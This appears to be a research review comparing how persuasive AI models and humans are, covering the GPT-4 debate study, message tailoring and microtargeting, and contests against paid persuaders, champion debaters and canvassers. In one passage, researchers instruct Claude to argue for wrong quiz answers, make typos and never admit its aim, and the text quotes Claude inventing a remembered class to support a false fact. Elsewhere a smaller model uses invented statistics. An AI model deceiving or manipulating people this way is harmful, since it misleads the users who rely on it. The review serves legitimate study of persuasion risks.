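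Commentators generally accepted the stronger claim until the correction. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), relied on the paper as first printed when he argued that GPT-4's ability to adapt its message instantly gave it a disproportionate advantage in political campaigns. That paper was the only study with tailoring among the seven that Hölbling and colleagues pooled in their meta-analysis.

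### Was GPT-4 weaker on strongly held opinions?

The researchers sorted the topics into three groups by how strong people's opinions were. GPT-4 with data had a clear advantage over people when opinions were weak or moderate. When opinions were strong, the odds rose by 64.2 percent, but the result was not significant, with a confidence interval from −14.7 to +216.1 percent.

That conclusion goes too far because it again treats a non-significant result as proof of a difference. The interval easily includes the overall estimate of 81.2 percent, and the estimates were imprecise because each group had only about a third of the data. The researchers also report that the advantage was significant in all three groups in their originally preregistered analysis, which left out the human debates with personal data.

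The groups are also a doubtful guide to how firmly participants held their views. The researchers had grouped the topics by how far answers lay from neutral on average in a separate survey, in which 20 people rated each topic. In the working paper, abortion and the death penalty are in the group with the weakest opinions, while school uniforms are in the group with the strongest. The researchers acknowledge there that the groups correlated very poorly with the strength of participants' own opinions. The experiment therefore leaves mostly open whether GPT-4 struggles against firm convictions.

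### How GPT-4's arguments differed from people's

Software that counts types of words scored GPT-4 much higher than the human debaters on logical and analytical language. People wrote longer texts that were easier to read, and they used "I" and "you" more often. Further analyses found that GPT-4 relied on facts and reasoning, while people told more stories, appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent, and expressed more support and trust.

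GPT-4's texts were shorter and used "you" less at least partly because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences per turn and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

Personal data barely changed GPT-4's style, but Salvi told Dolan that it did change which arguments GPT-4 chose. In debates on a universal basic income, for instance, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. The original paper called it an open question why tailored debates were so much more effective when the texts looked so alike. There may be less to explain after the correction, because although GPT-4 clearly could adapt its arguments to a person's politics, it is not certain that doing so changed more minds.

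### Untrained opponents and very short turns

GPT-4's opponents were survey workers paid a flat fee, writing under a time limit on a topic they had just been given. The researchers suggested testing opponents with experience of debating or campaigning. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that newer models were more persuasive than such people.

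The limit of one or two sentences per turn probably made GPT-4 less persuasive. It could write only three to six sentences in a whole debate, while people had ten minutes to write as much as they could. Hackenburg and colleagues link the advantage of newer models to how much information they can supply quickly, and GPT-4 could supply little in so few sentences. But short replies may also have suited this format, since a participant with three minutes to answer may not want to read several paragraphs. The experiment did not vary the length of replies, so it can't show which effect was larger.

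### Assigned sides and hardened opinions

Because software assigned the sides at random, many human debaters argued for something they did not believe and may have argued badly, a handicap GPT-4 did not share. The researchers first adjusted for how far each opponent agreed with their assigned side, which made no significant difference. They then kept only the debates in which the opponent's assigned side matched their earlier opinion. GPT-4 with data still came out ahead, with odds 122.8 percent higher than for human debaters. The interval ran from 6.2 to 367.3 percent, so the result supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

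The participants being persuaded were also defending a side they had been given. For example, someone who disliked school uniforms might have to argue for them. Their opponent would then argue against uniforms, so any movement towards the opponent would strengthen the participant's existing opinion. This happened in every group, so it does not bias the comparison between GPT-4 and people. But it means the experiment counted strengthening people's opinions as persuasion, as well as changing their minds.

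Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people defend their own opinions in debates with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. When the model combined personal data with invented statistics, 51 percent of participants moved towards its side, compared with 32 percent after reading a fixed text written by a person. However, only 33 people took part, none of them debated a live human opponent, and the false statistics may have caused much of the shift. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether GPT-4's advantage would persist among people defending their own views.

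Most debates seem to have had the opposite of the intended effect. In the working paper, people who debated another person moved on average 0.22 points away from their opponent, towards the side they had been told to defend. People also moved away on average when their opponent was GPT-4 without data or a person with data. On average, only those who debated GPT-4 with data moved towards their opponent, by 0.14 points. The researchers suggest that participants may have partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

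More than half of GPT-4's 0.36-point advantage over people (0.22 points) came from opinions moving the wrong way in human debates. Participants may have found GPT-4's arguments more convincing, or they may have hardened their positions less when they were not competing with another person. A control group that wrote arguments without an opponent would have helped separate these explanations by showing how far people's opinions move when they only make their own arguments.

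### Did it matter that people recognized the AI?

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, but those who debated a person identified their opponent correctly only 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Across all the debates, participants who thought they had faced an AI had 37.4 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent (interval 3.0 to 83.3 percent).

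This could mean that people give way more readily to a machine, perhaps because losing an argument to it is less embarrassing, or that people who found the arguments impressive concluded that an AI must have written them. When the researchers adjusted for whether participants believed their opponent was an AI, the advantage of GPT-4 with data fell only from 81.2 to 70.2 percent. They concluded that its arguments were probably better. The adjustment is not decisive, though, because participants stated their belief after the debate, when the arguments could already have influenced it.

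Newer experiments suggest that people's beliefs about whether they are talking with an AI can affect how easily they are persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others they were talking with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their views more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

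Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from participants knowing it was an AI. The effect was probably smaller than in Tomaino's studies, because the debate format required everyone to write a rebuttal even if they saw no point in it, and because experiments with AI labels on fixed messages mostly found no change in persuasion. Measuring the effect would require telling some participants before the debate that their opponent was an AI and others that it was a person, which Salvi and colleagues did not do.

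## Does tailoring a message to the individual make AI more persuasive?

After the correction, the GPT-4 debates no longer show that personal data made the model more persuasive. Other studies, some with far more participants, have tested tailoring on its own by comparing tailored messages with untailored ones. The experiments that measured political attitudes found little or no gain. When people rated advertisements, they usually favored the tailored versions.

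### When can tailoring help?

Tailoring can make a persuader more effective only if different people respond best to different messages and the persuader can predict who responds best to which. Suppose a city wants support for a new tram line and has two messages, one about shorter commutes and one about cleaner air. Half of its audience are commuters and half are retired. The table shows the messages' persuasive effects, in points, in two hypothetical cases.

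| Case | Message | Commuters | Retired people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shorter commutes | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A | Cleaner air | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | Shorter commutes | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B | Cleaner air | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

In case A, either message has an average effect of 4 points if the city sends it to everyone. Sending each group the message that works better for it raises the average to 6 points. In case B, the message about commutes works better for both groups, so tailoring adds nothing, even though commuters are much easier to persuade than retired people.

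The gain in case A depends on accurate predictions. If the city sends the right message to only three people in four, the average effect is 5 points and the gain falls to 1 point. If it sends the right message to only half of them, there is no gain.

The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what researchers compare a tailored message with. In case A, a matched message is 4 points more persuasive than a mismatched one, but only 2 points more than a single message for everyone. A study that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will therefore tend to overstate what a campaign would gain by tailoring.

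### Personal data in GPT-4's prompts

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten details about themselves, including their age, education, religion, occupation and party. While each participant was still taking the survey, software put one, three, five, seven or nine of these details into a prompt asking GPT-4 for an argument of about 200 words. The researchers told GPT-4 to tailor its arguments, tone and style to the person, but not to mention the details.

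Other participants read a generic GPT-4 message or one tailored to incorrect personal details, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about one of four policy positions. The table shows the persuasive effects in percentage points, with averages weighted toward the issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
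| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than the generic ones. The difference is not significant, and a rough calculation from its P-value gives an interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points. A gain of much more than 1 point is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a loss of 2 or 3 points is possible. The generic messages were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO. Almost nobody changed their mind about renewable energy, probably because most participants already agreed with the position.

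Giving GPT-4 more data did not clearly help either. Each extra detail added an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance, and messages based on nine details did about as well as those based on one.

GPT-4 wrote the wrongly tailored messages from the same instructions as the correctly tailored ones, and only the accuracy of the data differed. This makes them a useful control, because tailored messages could beat generic ones either by fitting the reader or because the instructions to tailor made GPT-4 write better. In this experiment, the wrongly tailored messages were about half as persuasive as the generic ones, a significant difference. The correctly tailored messages fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Writing for one particular person may therefore have weakened GPT-4's arguments, and accurate data may have only partly offset this.

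Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for the result. The strongest arguments may be the same for everyone, as in case B. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or written for a stereotype, as if all Democrats thought alike. A better model might avoid those mistakes, but no model can gain much from tailoring if everyone finds the same arguments strongest.

Research on messages written by people suggests that tailoring often adds little, though it sometimes helps. Hackenburg and Margetts cite work by Coppock and colleagues, who found that political messages tend to affect different groups in broadly similar ways, and by Tappin and colleagues, who found that targeting gave an advantage only on some issues.

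### Do tailored conversations work better than tailored messages?

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 Americans) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). Participants answered three questions about the policy before and after GPT-4 tried to persuade them. Some read a generic message and others read one tailored to their background and politics. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4. In one group it argued directly, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counseling method that encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

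Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 points, with no clear advantage for tailoring or conversation, although the researchers had expected the tailored message to beat the generic one and the conversations to do better still. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The researchers designed the experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. Their later calculations suggest that the experiments could also detect differences of about 1.5 points, but they could have missed a gain of 1 point.

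GPT-4 also had information about each participant's background when it argued with them in conversation. Even with this information and the chance to reply to objections, it was not clearly more persuasive than a generic text, though the conversations were only six turns long.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 changed the presentation of its messages more than the argument. When the researchers had a model sum up each of GPT-4's arguments in a sentence, the summaries for the generic and tailored messages overlapped heavily. This helped the researchers separate the effect of tailoring from that of argument quality, but it also limited the test, because the city in the tram example gains by giving people different arguments. GPT-4 did vary its arguments by party in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, but there was no clear gain there either.

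The experiments by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts measured how tailoring affects GPT-4's persuasiveness. Neither study included human persuaders, so they don't show whether people would tailor messages better.

### Ads matched to personality

The evidence looks more favorable to tailoring when researchers match ads to people's personalities and ask how persuasive the ads are. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did this in four studies, one with 440 participants in the UK and three with about 800 each. They focused on openness to experience, the tendency to seek out new things rather than prefer the familiar.

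In two of the studies, participants rated ten real political ads from Facebook, which a language model had scored for their appeal to people high in openness. In the other two, GPT-3 or ChatGPT rewrote ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The researchers measured how many standard deviations separated each ad's openness score from the participant's.

Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings of the original ads by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. It lowered ratings of ChatGPT's ads by 0.03 points and GPT-3's by 0.01, though the GPT-3 result just missed significance. These effects are very small, equivalent to between about a quarter of a point and 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

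Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up in a large population. In their simulation, removing the typical mismatch between ads and readers would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. However, they counted anyone who rated the ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, which does not mean that the person would change their opinion or their vote.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of traits and topics on 1,788 participants in seven studies. ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote ads for iPhones, sneakers and a trip to Rome, as well as appeals to exercise more and act on climate change. Of 33 effects, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. Matching messages to traits worked most consistently for openness and extraversion, and had no significant effect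 for agreeableness.

Most of these effects come from comparing messages written for different kinds of people, so they combine any benefit of a good match with any harm from a bad one. Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. In that study, ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured six to nine months earlier. It based each ad on the person's most distinctive trait.

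Participants who first saw the tailored ad for Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic ad (about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100). They also said they would pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each participant's answers to both ads, the differences shrank to 0.24 points and $58 but remained significant. For the sneakers, none of the differences was significant. Tailoring may help more with a weekend trip than with shoes because people want different things from a trip, such as museums or nightlife.

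In a preregistered study that showed each participant only one ad per topic, tailoring significantly raised ratings for both an iPhone and a climate speech. It had no significant effect on what people said they would spend or donate, which is closer to behavior than a rating is.

### Does a warning help?

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested whether telling people that ads are tailored to them removes any advantage of the tailoring, and found that it did not. In three studies with a total of 1,767 people, participants rated real political ads, presumably written by people rather than AI, and a language model identified which ads suited their level of openness. Participants rated the ads that did not suit them 0.15 to 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale, or about 4 to 5 points out of 100. But the researchers recruited only people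 with especially high or low openness, for whom a mismatch is largest, so the average difference in the whole population is probably smaller.

Half of the targeted ads came with a popup saying that the ad's style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader. The popups lowered ratings by 0.03 points in two of the studies and 0.06 in the third. Only the 0.06-point reduction was significant, and the researchers judged all three too small to matter. Participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. Matz and colleagues similarly found no significant change in preferences when they told participants that GPT-3 had written the ads for particular personalities. Neither experiment shows whether a warning would stop people from clicking on an ad or sharing it.

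### Do people or AI gain more from tailoring?

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared posts tailored by people with posts tailored by GPT-4.5 in two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to a very different person. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities, and they rated the posts.

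In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 people with academic training in behavioral science. In the second, 164 lay writers wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts.

GPT-4.5's posts raised more money than the human posts in both experiments, receiving an average of 14.2 percent of the bonus against 12.7 percent in the first, and 13.3 percent against 10.5 percent in the second. Tailored posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but did better in the second, with 13.7 percent of the bonus against 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between GPT-4.5 and the human writers in either experiment, so there is no sign that GPT-4.5's lead came from using personal data better.

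Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked in the second experiment because its writers knew their audience. This can explain the result only for the human writers, because GPT-4.5's posts had not changed. Some of the difference between the experiments may be due to chance.

The ratings from the second experiment show why it helps to include both generic and wrongly tailored messages. Participants gave GPT-4.5's correctly tailored posts 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Wrong tailoring made the posts less persuasive, while correct tailoring added nothing. Without the generic posts, the researchers would have seen only that correctly tailored posts scored 0.38 points higher than wrongly tailored ones, and might have concluded that correct tailoring made posts more persuasive.

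Participants saw all six posts together and had a fixed 10 cents, so money they gave to one charity was not available for another. The experiments show which posts attracted a larger share of donations, but can't show whether tailoring would increase the total amount people give.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Soon after Hackenburg and Margetts published their results, Teeny and Matz responded that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that age, gender and party are too crude a basis for tailoring compared with psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the personalization had been slight. But they pointed out that age and party also shape people's political views, and that campaigns can get data on these but rarely know a voter's personality. They added that they had measured attitudes directly, unlike several of the studies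 that found a benefit from tailoring.

The studies probably disagree partly because some measure how persuasive people rate a message to be, while others measure people's attitudes. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a charity chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

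Ratings can also understate the benefit of tailoring. In the second donation experiment, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, although participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts the same.

The choice of comparison probably matters as much. Most of the studies with ads compared ads that matched the person well with ads that matched poorly. When Hackenburg and Margetts made that comparison, well-matched messages also did better, by 1.7 points, but the difference was not significant. The studies also used different personal data and topics. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same participants political messages tailored to either their personality or their demographics, include generic messages, and measure both ratings and attitudes. None of these studies did so.

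### Hobbies, chat histories and past posts

Newer experiments have given models other kinds of personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 407 people in the UK. Participants read that experts had recommended a budget for the risks of a fictional flood barrier, then rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

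When the assistant had a neutral tone, these analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive. When it used greetings, praise and emojis, the estimates imply that the analogies made it about 4 points more persuasive. Averaged over the two tones, tailoring reduced persuasiveness by only about 1.4 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that tailoring makes AI less persuasive in general. Tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. In all four versions, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

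The analogies added about 21 words to the answers but no information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. The assistant also told participants that it was drawing on their background, whereas GPT-4 did not disclose its tailoring in the political experiments.

Yazan and colleagues also describe research by Lin and colleagues that shows how easily tailoring can be wrongly credited with persuading people. In three experiments, a chatbot adapted its answers to participants' political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as its most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference in persuasion.

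Chat history could reveal much more about a person than a short questionnaire. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile from a long survey, or no personal information. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on either kind of personalization, though personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, reported this result, and the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's view on a particular question, so it remains unclear whether a persuader with access to months of conversations would be more effective.

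Models can also tailor messages using a person's past posts on social media. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2, a model from 2023, write replies to toxic comments on Reddit. They tried 36 ways of generating the replies, some of which gave the model ten of the user's earlier posts or a summary of twenty. Crowdsourced raters found replies more persuasive when simple prompts combined the user's history with the surrounding conversation, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse.

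These raters had not written the posts the model used, so they could judge only whether a reply looked suitable. Cima and colleagues describe a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies adapted to a hateful post could make users more toxic, while a generic warning reduced their later hateful posts.

Tailoring might also have effects that build up over many messages. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), people rated individual messages encouraging exercise no differently when a model had adapted the messages to their personality, but their overall impressions varied with the share of adapted messages they had received. The study measured perceptions, and it's unclear whether anyone exercised more.

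### How large could the gain be?

Tailoring political messages to demographics and party could add perhaps 1 point on average over a good generic message, but the true effect could also be zero or slightly negative. A gain of more than 2 points is unlikely. The upper end of the interval from Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment is about 0.8 points, and Argyle and colleagues would probably have detected a gain of 1.5 to 2 points. Akbulut and colleagues report that a study of 19 models with about 77,000 participants also found only a small effect from personalization.

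A gain of 1 point would still be worth having. The generic messages in these experiments typically moved attitudes by about 3 to 6 points, so an extra point would increase their effect by roughly 15 to 35 percent. Once a campaign has the data, using a model to write a separate message for each voter costs very little.

The data would have to be accurate, however. Suppose a correctly tailored message gains 1 point over a generic one and a wrongly tailored message loses 3, which is about the loss Hackenburg and Margetts found. A campaign would then need accurate profiles for more than three quarters of its audience to do better than sending everyone the same message.

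The range is much wider for ads matched to personality. The only direct comparison with generic ads found a gain of about 7 points out of 100 in ratings of an ad for Rome, and a gain of about 3 points for a sneaker ad that could have been chance. None of these studies gives a comparable estimate of how much matching a political message to someone's personality would change their attitude.

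## Can people who are paid or trained to persuade beat AI?

Until early 2025, most of the people who competed with AI in these experiments were survey workers with little reason to care whether they changed anyone's mind. Beating them is weak evidence of how AI would do against a campaigner or a fundraiser.

Survey workers may do badly because they don't try hard or because they lack skill. Researchers can encourage effort by paying for results, and find skilled people by holding a contest or recruiting those who persuade for a living. The political consultants whom Hackenburg and colleagues compared with GPT-4 had the skill, but wrote fixed messages and could not answer a reader's objections. In newer experiments, people competing for prizes, champion debaters and professional fundraisers have tried to out-persuade AI in live conversation. AI was usually more persuasive, but its lead over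 skilled people was about half its lead over ordinary survey workers.

### A quiz with prizes for persuasion

Researchers ran a quiz experiment with 1,242 Americans in February 2025 and first reported it that May. About 350 were persuaders, who each received £5, and the 50 most persuasive received another £10. The others took the quiz with a human persuader, with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or alone as a control group.

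Each quiz taker answered ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions were true-or-false trivia, such as whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on a ship called the *Beagle*. Others offered a real answer and an invented one, and the rest asked about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time. For each question, the researchers told the persuader the correct answer (or, for forecasts, the recent trend) and whether to argue for or against it. The persuader and the quiz taker then chatted for two to three minutes. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

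The researchers instructed Claude to write briefly and casually, to make occasional typos and never to admit that it was arguing for a wrong answer. On the *Beagle* question, Claude told one quiz taker that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour*, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader told another quiz taker that the ship was the *Terrier*, and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain.

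| Persuader | Argued for | Quiz takers followed the advice | Quiz takers answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |

Across all questions, quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5 percent of the time and human advice 59.9 percent. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for right answers and 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones. Both differences are significant, but the smaller one was no longer significant when the researchers left out questions that nearly everyone could answer alone. The last two columns don't match exactly because the researchers judged forecasts in two ways. They counted an answer as following correct advice if it fitted the recent trend, but as accurate only if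 the prediction came true.

How often people followed advice overstates how much it persuaded them. People in the control group, who had no persuader, got 70 percent of the answers right, so many people who followed good advice would have given the same answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with the control group is more informative. When arguing for right answers, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and human persuaders raised it by 7.8. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered it by 15.1 points and human persuaders lowered it by 7.8. Claude's effect was therefore about 1.6 times the human effect for right answers and about 1.9 times for wrong ones.

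A second set of prizes rewarded accuracy. The 50 most accurate of the roughly 700 quiz takers with a persuader won £10 each, as did the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. Being misled therefore reduced a quiz taker's chance of winning a prize. Someone who received equal amounts of good and bad advice would have averaged about 69 percent correct with Claude and 70 percent with a person, which is no better than working alone.

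The experiment only partly addresses the objection about motivation, because the prizes may not have made people try very hard. About one persuader in seven could win, and the prize was only £10. Human persuaders typed an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, even though each chat lasted at least two minutes.

About 91 percent of quiz takers paired with Claude recognized it as an AI, while those paired with a human persuader were almost evenly split between thinking it was a person and thinking it was an AI. Among those with a human persuader, people who thought they were talking with an AI followed the advice about as often as people who thought they were talking with a person. This suggests that the belief made little difference, but the comparison involved only about 320 people and the researchers had not preregistered it.

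### Why did Claude's lead shrink during the quiz?

On the first question, Claude's advice was about 13 points more effective than human advice. The lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question, so by the tenth it was about 4 points. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers. The share of quiz takers who followed its wrong advice fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who followed its correct advice fell by a non-significant 0.45 points. Quiz takers seem to have become suspicious after catching Claude arguing for a wrong answer. Once they had remained at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. When the same thing happened with a human persuader, the rate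 fell only from 60.0 to 59.1 percent.

It isn't clear why people forgave the human persuaders. They may have attributed a person's wrong answer to ignorance but seen a confident, detailed wrong answer from Claude as deliberate. Claude's style may also have become tiresome. Another model reviewing the conversations found many more repeated phrases and rhetorical habits in Claude's advice than in people's. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, and the experiment did not vary either factor by itself.

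Claude's lead in this quiz was largest after a single conversation, which is all that most other experiments measure. But quiz questions have correct answers, so people can tell when an adviser has misled them more easily than they could in a debate about immigration or the monarchy. AI may therefore keep its lead for longer on political questions, or lose it for other reasons.

### What did a second model add?

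The latest version of the quiz study adds a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It had 559 new participants, of whom 374 talked with DeepSeek and 185 worked alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, such as whether Hollywood staged the moon landings. They recruited no new persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, using only the trivia questions and the questions with invented answers.

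DeepSeek's overall lead of 3.2 points (62.6 percent against 59.3 percent) was not statistically significant. It was significantly better than people at arguing for wrong answers, by 6.5 points, but not at arguing for right ones, where it led by 2.1 points. On these questions, people followed correct advice from human persuaders about 90 percent of the time, which left little room for any AI to do better.

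The researchers now conclude that AI's advantage over motivated people depends on the model and on whether it is telling the truth. The evidence that the model matters is stronger, since Claude was significantly more effective than DeepSeek on the same questions. The comparison between DeepSeek and people is weaker evidence than the original experiment, because the researchers recruited the two groups of participants at different times and did not assign them at random.

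The new version also reports that Claude used words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", more often than people did. In a statistical analysis, this accounted for a small part of its lead. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive than Claude.

### A tournament to find the best ordinary persuaders

The £10 prize in the quiz was a modest incentive. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for much stronger human opponents for AI in arguments about public policy. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. They posted the results in June 2026 and revised them that November.

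The AI persuaders were six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning historic objects like the Parthenon Marbles. All the persuaders argued for the stated position.

The first human group was 132 Prolific workers chosen to resemble the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received £10 more, which is close to the arrangement in the quiz experiment.

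To find more talented people, the researchers held a three-week tournament. It began with 1,154 Prolific workers, who had 9,475 conversations with 2,634 persuadees. The people with the highest estimated persuasive ability advanced after each of the four rounds. The researchers then invited about the top tenth to compete with AI, and 87 took part. By then they had practiced for about three hours, over 13 conversations on average.

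The finalists were also paid better. They earned £24 an hour, competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, and received a bonus for every conversation. The bonus was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so someone half as persuasive as AI would earn £7.50. On average they earned about £8 per conversation.

The table shows each human group's persuasive effect in the experiments on attitudes, and AI's lead over that group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

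| Human comparator | Number of persuaders | Human effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

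The selected laypeople moved attitudes by 2.5 points more than the random ones. Some of them must have done well in the tournament by luck, but the researchers measured their persuasiveness again in new conversations, so luck does not explain the difference. However, the selected group also had more practice and much better pay, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from natural talent.

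These results confirm that survey workers are a weak comparator. Random laypeople had little more than half the effect of the elite debaters. AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as the laypeople but only about 1.5 times as persuasive as the debaters, so its lead over the laypeople was nearly twice its lead over the debaters. Earlier studies that compared AI only with survey workers may well have been right that AI was ahead, but its lead would have been much smaller against more persuasive people.

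### Champion debaters

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. The researchers chose debaters because earlier work had found that arguments full of facts are effective at changing views on policy, and competitive debaters train to produce such arguments quickly.

The debaters had three weeks' notice and voted on which policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. Everyone else, including the AI models, then had to argue for the same positions. The researchers paid the debaters £30 an hour for research and for the conversations, and offered them the same prizes and bonuses as the selected laypeople. The bonuses came to about £159 per debater.

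The debaters were the most persuasive people in the first experiment, but AI still led by 4.6 points. The debaters' estimated effect was only 1.1 points above that of the selected laypeople, and the confidence intervals overlap a great deal. Years of competitive debating may therefore make someone little more persuasive than a talented amateur with a few hours' practice, at least in a private chat.

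One possible reason is that competitive debaters practice for a different task. They usually speak to judges who compare two sides and reward good rebuttals. In these experiments, they typed to one member of the public who might know little about the subject, and they had no opposing speaker to rebut.

### Did coaching help?

The researchers invited the debaters back for a second experiment, and 43 came. Before competing again, they spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against the AI and read the instructions it had followed. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and ask at any point what the AI would have written in their place.

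The debaters' messages became 19 percent longer, and the number of fact-checkable claims they made rose by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have risen at all.

AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The 4.6-point lead in the first experiment was calculated differently, so comparing the two figures may understate how much coaching helped. In an analysis that treats both experiments the same way, AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. Coaching may therefore have closed up to a third of the gap, though some of this could be chance because the estimate of the debaters' own improvement is uncertain.

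Eight hours is also a short time to learn a new way of arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues had hoped that people might learn from AI as board game players have, but those players studied strong programs for much longer. By the end of the second experiment, the debaters had spent about 16 paid hours preparing and had practiced in about 25 conversations. Canvassers may have thousands of conversations over their careers. The experiment is weak evidence of how good people could become with a year of such coaching.

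### Did any individual beat AI?

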